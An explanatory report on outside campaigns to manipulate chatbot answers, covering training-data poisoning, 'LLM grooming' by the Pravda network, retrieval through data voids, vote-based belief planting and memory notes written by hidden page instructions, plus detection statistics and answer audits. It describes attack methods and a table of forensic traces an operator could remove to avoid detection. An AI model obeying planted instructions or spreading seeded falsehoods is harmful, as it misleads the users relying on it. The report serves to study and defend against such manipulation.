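# Detecting automated campaigns to manipulate language models, and whether detection can keep pace with generation

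## What is a manipulation campaign against a language model, and what is there to detect?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about news, products, medicine and elections. A manipulation campaign against a language model is a sustained, organised effort by outsiders to change the chatbot's answers by planting or shaping the material that the model learns from or that the chatbot fetches when someone asks a question. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites that automatically copy, translate and republish propaganda in enormous volume.

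Outside material can influence a chatbot's answer through four routes: the text the model trains on, the ratings used to tune it, the pages the chatbot searches, and the notes it keeps about a user.

### Four routes into an answer

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The developer collects a vast amount of text, largely from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts that text well. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public web archive. Each monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council.

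An outsider can't edit a training set, but anyone can publish pages for a crawler to find or post text on other people's pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would get through the processing that turns crawled pages into training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. To avoid affecting live sites, they replaced real comments with planted ones in stored copies, then ran the copies through the tools that open developers use. About 72% of the planted comments remained after the pages were reduced to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for layout, language and quality. Together, these rates imply a success rate of about 0.13%, or roughly one in every 750 pages tried. The filters weren't designed to detect propaganda, and they removed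 pages with ordinary comments at a similar rate.

Manipulation that goes undetected can last as long as the model does. DFRLab writes that the only fix for poisoned weights is a full and very expensive retrain, which may be a little too pessimistic. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on planted text and then gave them clean instruction tuning. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the planted preference, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. Both models are tiny by current standards, so this is only a hint that later training weakens the effect.

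Ratings can influence a model during tuning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives the model a prompt, scores its responses against several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some of those signals can come from the public. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra signal, one of several changes in an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. OpenAI thought the clicks had probably amplified the shift toward flattery, although nobody had attacked the model.

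Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues showed in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) how someone could do this on purpose. Their attacker asks the model to flip a coin and output either a true sentence or a false one, then upvotes the false one whenever it appears. When the developer next trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to assert the falsehood, even in unrelated conversations. A few hundred votes were enough for models with 7 billion weights. However, the planted examples made up 10% of the training set in the main experiments, a far larger share than one person could supply to a product with millions of users. The effect lasts until the developer retrains the model or restores an earlier version.

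In retrieval, the chatbot runs a search when a user asks a question and adds text from the pages it fetches to the prompt before the model answers. To influence the answer, an outsider needs only a page that ranks well, which is easiest in a data void, a topic on which few reliable pages exist. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) explains that when mainstream outlets haven't covered a subject, the search returns the sites that have, and some of those exist to spread disinformation. A planted page works for as long as it stays online and in the search index, unless the chatbot's operator blocks the domain. The campaign can then move to another address. According to the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the Pravda network's managers changed or redirected its web addresses each time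 researchers discovered more of them.

Many chatbots also keep notes about each user, such as their job or preferred news source, and insert them into later prompts. Outsiders normally have no access to these notes. But a chatbot that can open web pages and save notes may follow an instruction hidden in a page and save a note that the page's author wrote. The note affects only that user and remains until the user or the provider deletes it.

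### Data poisoning and LLM grooming

The terms "data poisoning" and "LLM grooming" overlap, and researchers use them inconsistently. Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a model's training data to change its behaviour. LLM grooming means publishing large amounts of slanted or false material on the open web so that language models absorb or cite it. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, introduced the term "LLM grooming" in February 2025 and described the practice as similar to data poisoning but much more covert. UTS (2025), published on the University of Technology Sydney's website, treats the two terms as synonyms.

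Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, make the clearest distinction between poisoning and grooming. In their account, a poisoner can write directly into the training data, and the attack affects the model only through training. A groomer only publishes pages, which can affect the model's output through training or when a search retrieves them. They add that poisoning is more effective with more planted samples, while grooming is more effective in data voids, where nothing competes with the planted story.

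Shi and colleagues' distinction based on access doesn't match how others use the word "poisoning". Graf and colleagues call their comment scheme poisoning, although their attacker can do only what an ordinary web user can, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that grooming and poisoning overlap. A groomed page is also poison if it ends up in a training set, but not if chatbots only find it by searching.

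The more useful difference for detection is the size of the campaign. Grooming leaves a large public trail, but poisoning may not. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

### What separates a campaign from bias, advocacy and marketing

Descriptions of campaigns often use the words "persistent", "bot-driven" and "coordinated". A persistent effort goes on for months and resumes after someone removes its material. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts how users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into offensive posts, which got it shut down after 16 hours. Their effort was hostile and deliberate but not persistent. At the other extreme, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes research on software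 accounts that learn over many rounds when to post and how to avoid detection.

A campaign is bot-driven if software does the publishing, regardless of who or what wrote the text. The Pravda network's software, for example, republishes other outlets' articles and writes none itself. A campaign is coordinated if several accounts or sites act on a common plan. Newspapers that print the same agency story also look alike, so evidence of coordination has to be more similarity than independent publishers would show.

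A slanted answer alone is poor evidence of a manipulation campaign, because governments publish a great deal for human readers and models absorb it along with everything else. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a catalogue of 118 million state-media articles, found that state media supplies up to 17.8% of the Uyghur text in web data. Prospect's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* reports a study that found more than ten times as many documents from Chinese state media as from Chinese Wikipedia in training collections. In the same study, models' answers about Chinese politics tended to favor the government.

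Censorship laws can have the same effect as flooding. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes preparing data for a new model, attributes the single viewpoint of much Russian-language web text to legal suppression of the alternatives, and discusses this separately from the Pravda network. A developer may reasonably want to filter both, but there are no hidden operators to detect behind a censorship law.

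Search settings can also produce a slant that looks like the work of a campaign. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 chatbot answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 4.0% of those in Latvian. The gap didn't widen as the vote approached, and the researchers attribute it mainly to how the chatbots retrieve pages.

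Honest advocacy and marketing are harder to distinguish from a manipulation campaign because they are also organised efforts. Companies have long tuned their pages to rank well in search engines, and an industry now offers to do the same for chatbots. The American Sunlight Project distinguishes manipulation campaigns by their malign intent. Investigators can't observe intent directly, so they look for signs of it, especially concealment of who is publishing and for whom.

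Those signs don't always agree. Delo's *Zavajajoče besede robotskih sogovornikov*, a Slovenian newspaper article that relays reporting by Politico, describes the website of a "Hanover Institute for Public Policy", which had about 150 unsigned articles on Israel and the Palestinians, written for machines to pick up. The institute doesn't exist. A French advertising agency's subcontractor was behind the site, and the reporting rests on documents that the company itself filed with the US Justice Department. The operator therefore disclosed the work to a regulator but hid it from anyone who encountered the articles through a chatbot. This still seems to be a campaign, since the invented institute serves only to make an interested party look independent, but a definition that required secrecy from the authorities would miss it.

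### Four things to look for

"Detecting a campaign" can mean any of four tasks, each with its own false positives and misses. Coordination detection tries to identify who is publishing by looking for groups of accounts or sites that behave too much alike. AI-text detection estimates whether a machine wrote a given text. Data screening looks for documents that would do harm if used in training. Answer auditing means asking chatbots a fixed set of questions and recording whether their answers have changed.

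| Object of detection | Evidence | An innocent case it can flag | A campaign it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is publishing | Accounts, web addresses, posting times, links between sites | News sites that run the same agency story | One person with one well-placed site |
| Whether a machine wrote the text | Wording and its statistical patterns | An honest page that its author drafted with a chatbot | Human-written propaganda that software merely copies |
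| Whether a document harms training | The document's content and its effect on a trained model | A page that quotes propaganda in order to refute it | Pages that reach users only through search |
| Whether answers have changed | Answers and citations over time | A change in the provider's search settings | A backdoor that no question in the set triggers |

People often infer one row from another, for instance by assuming that a machine-written article came from a propagandist. That inference gets weaker as honest publishers increasingly write with chatbots, even if the AI-text detector works perfectly.

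### Precision, false positives and rare events

A true positive is a guilty item that the detector flags, and a false positive is an innocent item that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are guilty. When guilty items are rare, a detector can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision.

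Take 1,000,000 web pages, of which 1,000 are planted. A detector catches 95% of the planted pages and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 950 planted pages and, out of 999,000 innocent ones, 9,990. Precision is 950 out of 10,940, or about 9%. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged page would give more than four working weeks to innocent ones. With a false positive rate of 0.01% and the same 95% catch, the detector flags about 100 innocent pages, and precision rises to about 90%. In general, where *p* is the share of planted pages, *t* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate:

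precision = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

One in a thousand is a high estimate for the share of planted pages. DFRLab counted roughly 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl by November 2025. In a single crawl of 2 billion items, that would be one in 50,000. The comparison is rough because the pages accumulated over many crawls and the count covers only one language of one network. At that rate, the detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag 38,000 planted pages and 20 million others, a precision of about 0.2%. Even with a 0.01% false positive rate, precision would be only about 16%.

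How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged page. A developer who silently drops 1% of a crawl loses little, as long as the dropped pages aren't concentrated in one small language or on one subject. A platform that closes accounts, or a researcher who names a publisher as a foreign agent, can't rely on a detector with 9% precision.

Many studies instead report AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random guilty item a higher score than a random innocent one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfection yields 1. AUC sums up performance at every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use on a web crawl. If the scores of planted and innocent pages form two bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of planted pages at a 1% false positive rate has an AUC of about 0.9975. That looks nearly perfect, but the detector's precision in the example is still 9%. Raising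 the threshold until the false positive rate falls to 0.01% would bring precision to about 86%, but the detector would then catch only about 60% of planted pages, missing 400 of the 1,000. Reaching the 90% precision above while still catching 95% therefore requires a better detector.

All of these figures are for single pages, but campaigns rarely publish just one. If a planted site has 100 pages, the detector with the 1% false positive rate should flag about 95 of them, compared with about one on an innocent site of the same size. Pooling flags by site or account would therefore make even a mediocre detector useful, as long as its errors are independent. Often they won't be, because a detector that mistakes one clumsily translated page for a planted one will probably make the same mistake on the rest of that site.

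## How have known campaigns been found?

Investigators found the Pravda network by hand. *PORTAL KOMBAT* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that watches for foreign interference online, describes how they started from one news site, pravda-fr.com, and ended with a list of 193.

### From one French site to 193

The French site, pravda-fr.com, was one of five. The others were aimed at German, Polish, Spanish and English speakers. All five had the same page code, the same sections and the same address on a server in Russia. Their layout resembled that of a group of 41 sites whose names mostly combined a Ukrainian city with "-news.ru". Both groups also used the same favicon, the small icon in a browser tab. To confirm the connection, the investigators tried all 255 addresses in the range that hosted the "-news.ru" sites and found pravda-fr.com at one of them. They also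 used the addresses to find 147 other portals covering Russian and Ukrainian towns, the oldest from 2013.

The five newest sites published 152,464 articles in under three months, about 1,700 a day, all copied from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites. The network's English-language Telegram channel slowed only slightly between 1 and 6 in the morning, and it exceeded nine posts an hour only twice. Machine translation also left errors, such as a French article that called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "the Column". In November 2023 the five sites averaged about 31,000 visits each.

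VIGINUM took all this for propaganda aimed at people. It found that the sites had tried to improve their search rankings, with some success on narrow topics. The French site wasn't among the first Google results for "France Ukraine", but it was the top result for "leader palestine syndicate", a query with far less competition.

A year later, DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, added to the evidence pointing to TigerWeb, a web agency in Russian-occupied Crimea, and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, as the network's operators. TigerWeb's logo appears on archived copies of two early sites. The agency's website also shared a Google AdSense code with fourteen news sites. This code identifies the account that collects advertising income. It is better evidence than the logo, since anyone can copy a logo but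 few people would send their advertising income to a stranger.

The network kept growing after the French report publicized it. Within weeks, the European Digital Media Observatory's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* reported that it had expanded across the EU. By early 2025, DFRLab had counted 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) puts the total at more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages.

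### The missing readers

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project proposed that the network's main audience was software. Its researchers counted 97 distinct sites and recorded what ten of them, chosen at random, published over 48 hours. From that sample, they estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year.

That estimate was shaky because one Serbian-language site supplied over half of the sample. Without it, the same method gives about 2 million. But the sample also missed the site aimed at the United States, which published more in 48 hours than all ten sampled sites together. CheckFirst's later total of 15 million articles since June 2023, or roughly 4.5 million a year, suggests that the estimate was about right.

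Hardly anyone seemed to read the network's sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. Its twelve working X accounts averaged about 24 followers and all followed one another.

The pages were also unpleasant to use. They had no search function, photos overlapped the text, and home pages sometimes wouldn't scroll. The American Sunlight Project contrasted this with the Russian state broadcaster RT, which runs well-designed sites and has spent heavily to reach Americans. It argued that if the Pravda network's managers had wanted human readers, they would have invested in marketing and better pages. It concluded that the most likely audience was the crawlers that feed search engines and the scrapers that collect training data.

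The group also suggested two other motives. Saturating the web makes people more likely to come across a claim, and people tend to believe a claim more readily when several apparent sources repeat it. The group noted that all three motives could apply at once.

The argument's points about traffic and timing are weaker than they look. According to DFRLab, the American site first appeared on 4 November 2024, so its 955 visits came in its first full month. The American Sunlight Project noted that the network started in February 2023, months after ChatGPT's release. But DFRLab found articles dating from 2014 on the network's predecessor sites, and the old and new sites load their articles through the same internal interface. The basic publishing system therefore existed long before chatbots were popular.

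### Links from Wikipedia and other websites

An unread page can still have influence if other websites cite it. VIGINUM noticed an early case in December 2023, when an editor added two pravda-fr.com articles as sources to a day-old French Wikipedia page about a naval operation in the Red Sea.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, written with CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly four in five were on Russian or Ukrainian pages, and only 133 were on English ones. The most-linked domain was crimea-news.com, one of the network's old regional portals.

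DFRLab sees signs of coordination in the overlap between biographies in different languages, but a count of links doesn't show who added them or why. Some of the Ukrainian pages with these links gave detailed accounts of Russian military losses, which a Kremlin operator would have little reason to promote. Many of the links probably came from ordinary editors who needed a source for a local event.

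DFRLab and CheckFirst examined 153 Community Notes on X that linked to the network. Community Notes are corrections that users write and attach to other people's posts, and most of these notes included the link to debunk a claim or to point out its Russian origin. Counting every link as a success for the campaign would therefore include links from its critics.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, found that hundreds of English-language websites linked to the pro-Russia network, and that more than 80% of the citations it analysed treated the network as a credible source (Down, 2025, *Hundreds of websites are now linking to pro-Russia propaganda*). These links make the campaign harder to contain, because a developer who blocks the network's own domains may still collect its claims from independent sites that repeat them.

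### The German edition and its sources

The German public broadcaster NDR analysed the network's German edition in 2026. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech account of the work, gives a total of more than 800,000 articles since June 2023. About 80% of the sources were Telegram channels. Katharina Bews, the journalist behind the analysis, concluded that the articles were intended primarily for chatbots.

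The total of 800,000 articles over three years is plausible. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* gave 376,700 articles for Germany, and a later count by Aksyonova for the Ukrainian outlet Detector Media gave 642,000. The total averages about 730 articles a day, but NDR found only about 100 a day in June 2026. Either the German edition had slowed sharply or the two figures count different things.

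The Spanish edition also draws on Telegram. Maldita.es' *A third of their content ends up on Pravda* (2025) followed 25 channels and found a third of their posts on the network's sites. One "alternative news" channel with about 25,000 subscribers supplied more than 9,000 posts in roughly half a year. So people read some of this material on Telegram, even if they ignore the copies on the websites.

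Some of it may also be machine-written before the network copies it. Şimşek (2026), in *Russia’s AI disinformation campaign linked to Israel-based think tank*, reports that OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts for several Telegram channels, including Lahme Ente ("Lame Duck"), which has about 20,000 subscribers. NDR lists a channel of that name among the German edition's sources. If it is the same channel, an AI-text detector could correctly flag an article on a Pravda site without revealing anything about who runs the site.

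### Which traces could a careful operator remove?

| Trace | How it helped investigators | Could an operator remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure | Common addresses, icons, page code and advertising codes tied the sites together | Yes, by building and hosting each new site separately, but archived copies of old sites remain |
| Source credits | Each article named the channel or outlet it came from | Yes, at no cost |
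| Copied text | Identical articles appeared on many sites | Partly: a language model can reword each copy, but the sites would still cover the same stories |
| Translation errors | Literal renderings from Russian pointed to Russian-speaking operators | Yes, with better translation |
| Volume and timing | Sites published more than a newsroom could write, at all hours | Timing yes, volume only by publishing less |
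| Absent readers | Few visits and followers made the output look strange | Partly: an operator can buy traffic and followers, which may leave traces of their own |

Most of these fixes take little effort, and language models have made two of them easier. If each site in the network had used its own host, page design and icon, VIGINUM would have had far fewer leads to follow from pravda-fr.com. TigerWeb is in a worse position than a new operator, because web archives preserve a decade of its mistakes.

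Publishing less is harder for a campaign that works by flooding the web, but some campaigns don't depend on volume. A few pages may be enough in a data void, where little else has been written on the topic, and a smaller operation would avoid most of the attention that 15 million articles attract.

### Cases from outside Russia

The invented Hanover Institute published too little for its volume to attract notice. Web forensics might have linked its site to others, but a filing could show who ordered the work.

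A much larger case is Glassbridge, Google's name for a network of Chinese public relations firms that publish state media under other brands. Google's threat intelligence group identified the firms in 2024. When DFRLab looked for Glassbridge pages in Common Crawl, it found the addresses but no article text in the pages it checked. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's crawler downloads pages without running it. Paid press releases on the same domains didn't depend on JavaScript, so the crawler could read them.

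The Pravda sites are much easier to crawl because they publish a sitemap, a list of page addresses that a crawler would otherwise have to find itself. Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024, and the count reached 40,000 a year later.

News sites routinely publish sitemaps for search engines, and the Chinese firms may have just chosen a modern website template, so these choices don't show that one operator was trying to reach models and the other wasn't. DFRLab thinks the success of such campaigns often depends on chance.

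### Were language models the intended audience?

The American Sunlight Project wrote that the Pravda network "may" have been built to flood language models. By April 2026, DFRLab had called it "almost certainly" intended to shape the models' answers. Neither organization had a document from TigerWeb stating this aim.

A lack of human readers is weak evidence that a campaign was aimed at language models, because propaganda aimed at people often fails too. *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen* (Bernhard, 2026) describes a Russian campaign known as Matryoshka that targeted German state elections with fake news reports and reached almost nobody. If every network aimed at models lacked readers, and half of those aimed at people did too, finding a network without readers would only double the odds that it was aimed at models.

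Leaked files provide better evidence that some Russian propagandists want to influence models. Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen* relays an analysis of files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor that works for the Kremlin. A project plan from January 2026 describes a German-language imitation of Wikipedia with more than 200,000 pages, partly meant to train AI platforms such as ChatGPT on disinformation. Staff were to supply about 500 hand-edited articles a month. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting on 73 of the agency's documents, gives a lower figure, at least 100 edited articles a month. It describes two goals, changing search results and "training" six AI platforms.

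John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, has been similarly open. The Decoder quotes him telling a conference that more diverse information has more influence on the training of future AI. But Dougan isn't known to run the Pravda network, and the Social Design Agency is best known for a different operation, Doppelgänger, which imitates real news outlets. Their plans make it more plausible that TigerWeb has the same goal, but don't prove it.

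Several other motives fit the evidence:

- **Search ranking.** Shevchenko began his career in web development and search optimisation, according to a group of Russian exiles cited by Centrum.cz. Sitemaps and narrow topics help a site reach people through Google. They also help it reach chatbots that search the web, so an operator can pursue both audiences with the same page.
- **Payment by volume.** A contractor who has to report large numbers to a client would have little reason to care about readers. This could explain why the Basque-language site carried no news specific to the Basque Country when the American Sunlight Project checked. TigerWeb does work for clients tied to the Russian-backed government of Crimea, but no published contract shows how anyone pays for the Pravda network.
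- **Advertising.** The shared AdSense code suggests that the older portals earned money this way. It can't explain much of the later expansion, since a site with 955 visits a month earns next to nothing.
- **Evading sanctions.** The EU restricts RT and other Russian outlets. Copying their articles to new addresses keeps the material available to Europeans, including Wikipedia editors.

The network's American site appeared one day before the 2024 presidential election. That timing suits an audience of voters better than a training set, since a developer might not use the text for months. A chatbot with web search could have found the site sooner, however. The network's verbatim copying is also a poor way to influence training. Developers such as Meta remove duplicates from their data, so the hundredth copy of an article may add nothing, and an operator who had studied the process would vary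 the wording.

If the sites began to reword each copy, or rearranged their articles as answers to the questions that people ask chatbots, models would look like a more likely target. A site's instructions to crawlers could also be evidence, because they can set different rules for search engines and AI companies' training crawlers. None of this would be conclusive, since rewording also helps a network avoid detection.

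Internal records would be much better evidence of intent. Bernhard (2026) reports in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* that a hack of Dougan's systems exposed his financiers and the extent of his work for Russia. Similar records from TigerWeb could show what its client was buying. A contract that paid for citations by chatbots would establish that the client meant to influence them. If TigerWeb was instead paid by the article, that would suggest nobody involved had cared about the lack of readers.

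## Can manipulation be seen in a model's answers?

Researchers who can't see an operator's records can instead audit what chatbots tell people. Since 2024, audits for Russian propaganda have reported rates from about 5% to about 70%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers designed the audits.

### How an answer audit works

The auditor first chooses which claims to test. Most audits use known falsehoods, so that coders can mark an answer wrong without much argument. The result depends heavily on how obscure the claims are. A famous hoax is an easy test for a chatbot that can search the web, because it will find fact-checks, whereas a false report about one Ukrainian village may have no rebuttal anywhere.

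The same claim can be put into very different questions. In June 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, used three wordings for each claim. One asked neutrally for the facts, another assumed that the claim was true and asked for more information, and the third openly sought disinformation (Sankaran, 2024, *Top AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, report warns*). A chatbot that writes a fake article on request has a safety problem, but it hasn't misled the person who asked. Auditors who want to know what ordinary users see therefore need to report the results of the neutral questions separately. For its audit of the 2026 US elections, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each state it covered and only five adversarial ones.

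Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so auditors also need to repeat each question. GDI asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken control of the village of Volnoye, which it hadn't. The answers fell into four categories: finding no evidence for the claim, reporting it with a warning, attributing it to the Russian defence ministry without comment, and simply saying yes. An auditor who asked only once could have recorded any of these.

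Repeating a prompt is no substitute for asking more questions, though. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 prompts to four chatbots, using four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. For three of the chatbots, answers to the same prompt disagreed about a false claim only 3–4% of the time, so most of the repeats added little information. If all 416 answers were independent, an observed rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If the effective sample is closer to 52 (13 prompts times four chatbots), the margin is about 6 points.

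Finally, auditors have to code the answers, and their most important choice is whether to record citation and endorsement separately. An answer can cite a propaganda site to debunk it, or repeat propaganda without citing anything. Alyukov and colleagues recorded both and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim, while Microsoft's Copilot gave nearly all the links to the Pravda network. An audit that counted only links would have missed most of the false answers.

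Counting links can also miss sources. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, but only one produced citations, so GDI's researchers had to read the answers to work out where the material came from.

Some auditors now use a language model to score answers. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian benchmark that put 75 questions to 60 models, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring the answers from 1 to 5. Claude models ranked highest. Disinformation experts validated the scoring, but a second set of scores from another developer's model would show whether Claude Opus 4.5 had scored Claude models too generously.

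### From a third of answers to a twentieth

NewsGuard's 2024 audit tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from John Mark Dougan's network of fake American news sites. Each chatbot received 57 prompts, for a total of 570, according to Futurism's *Top Chatbots are Parroting Russian Propaganda, Report Finds*. About a third of the answers repeated the stories.

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit made LLM grooming widely known. According to The Daily Declaration (2025), NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 falsehoods that the Pravda network had spread. Meduza (2025) reports that 33% of the answers repeated the network's narratives.

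It's a little odd that two unrelated networks produced the same rate, since the results could easily have differed if the audits had measured how well each network had planted its stories. The audits may instead have measured how chatbots of that period handled obscure false claims, whoever had published them. The 2024 design also allows another explanation, because a chatbot that complied with every open request for disinformation and answered all other questions perfectly would score exactly a third. Futurism reports failures on ordinary questions too, so compliance with open requests can't explain the whole rate, but a single combined rate doesn't show how much it explains.

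Alyukov and colleagues ran their test in April 2025, a month after NewsGuard's report. Five of their 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, three covered broad claims that major outlets had debunked, and five matched details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as particular names and places. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to the Pravda network. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim.

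The researchers made three criticisms of the NewsGuard audit. NewsGuard hadn't published its full prompts or coding rules, the audit relied on obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and it counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated the claim. The third criticism would explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%.

But Copilot did much worse than the low average in the Alyukov study. It gave 104 of the answers and accounted for almost all of the 34 links, so about a third of its answers linked to the network. Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without endorsing the claim, about ten presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

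Developers have since replaced the models in all three of these audits, so the rates are a record of 2024 and early 2025.

### Newer models and harder questions

For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot they asked about the monastery corrected the premise. Across all the questions, chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time.

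NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, a comparison that the other audits lack. Chatbots exposed users to unchallenged falsehoods less often than search results did, so a failure rate of a quarter is less bad than it looks on its own. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the results, although they still challenged the falsehoods most of the time.

GDI's October 2026 study found much worse results, using questions built from data voids on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote. When asked about contested or false claims, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71% of another 128.

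Answers that reported a claim with a warning still counted as repeating it. The two models repeated claims at nearly the same rate, but Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. That works out to about 20% of all Claude's answers and about 34% of Mistral's. Claude did better even though it read more high-risk Russian sites than Mistral, including the state outlets TASS, RT and Sputnik, which GDI never saw Mistral read.

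Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. This is a fake human rights group that the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and that the EU and US have sanctioned. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the group's articles and wrote prompts in English, French and German. One claim was that Ukraine processes dead soldiers into meat products.

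The model rejected or debunked the claim in some way in 52% of answers. Another 16.6% endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. The remaining 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the material came from a sanctioned source. The failure rate is about 17%, or 48% if this last group is counted as failures.

OpenAI objected that Demos had used GPT-4.1 Mini, a retired model that OpenAI had offered only to developers, never in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished its raw models from its finished product. These are fair objections to using the study to measure public exposure, because a consumer chatbot adds its own search system and instructions. They matter less for other companies' applications, which developers often build on small, cheap models like these.

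### The Latvian election

The audits so far start from known falsehoods. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, at a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, instead asked Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews about a real election and checked which sources they cited. Answers cited hostile-state sources 34.6% of the time in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

The details suggest that this did not come from a campaign aimed at Latvia's Russian speakers, although such a campaign would produce a similar result. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that only 44 of 4,531 hostile citations, or 1%, led to the Pravda network. Even if each of those appeared in a separate answer about Latvia, the network would have been cited in fewer than one in 400 of the 18,263 answers. The assistants much more often cited the Russian foreign ministry,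 Sputnik, long-established Russian-language websites and Ruwiki, a Russian alternative to Wikipedia, all of which publish openly for human readers.

The researchers then repeated the exercise for the Swedish election, bringing the total to 31,739 answers. Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources 20.9% of the time, compared with at most 0.6% in Swedish, English, Arabic and Somali. Arabic and Somali are also minority languages in Sweden, so a general weakness in minority languages can't explain the Russian result. A large Russian campaign aimed at Sweden's Russian-speaking voters also seems unlikely. The simpler explanation is that the assistant searches in Russian when asked a question in Russian, and much of what it finds comes from state outlets. Latvia's rate is still about 14 percentage points higher than Sweden's. The researchers attribute this to Latvia's Russian-language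 media environment, which reflects years of Russian influence efforts.

The answers were generally factual. Their more common fault was not identifying their sources. Only 42 of the 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media named the outlet in the text.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Audit | Questions | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 falsehoods from the Pravda network | Answers repeating the network's narratives | 33% |
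| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, from famous to very obscure claims | Answers supporting the claim | 5% |
| Same | Same | Answers linking to the Pravda network | 8% |
| NPR | 30 recent false stories from three countries | Answers that failed to debunk the story | About 25% |
| Demos | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Answers that could serve its interests | 16.6% |
| GDI | Claims with little mainstream coverage | Answers repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |
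| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Election questions in Russian about Latvia | Answers citing any hostile-state source | 34.6% |

Two of the audits reported rates of about a third, but they measured very different things. One counted false stories, and the other counted links to a wide range of outlets, mostly in accurate answers. If Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues had counted only the Pravda network, as Alyukov and colleagues did, their rate would have been close to zero.

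The wording of a question can change the result a lot even when the topic stays the same. In the Latvian study, 80% of the answers cited a hostile-state source when the question was about discrimination against Russian speakers, compared with 56.7% when it was a neutral question about minority-language rights. The neutral rate is still far above the study's average, so the topic mattered as well.

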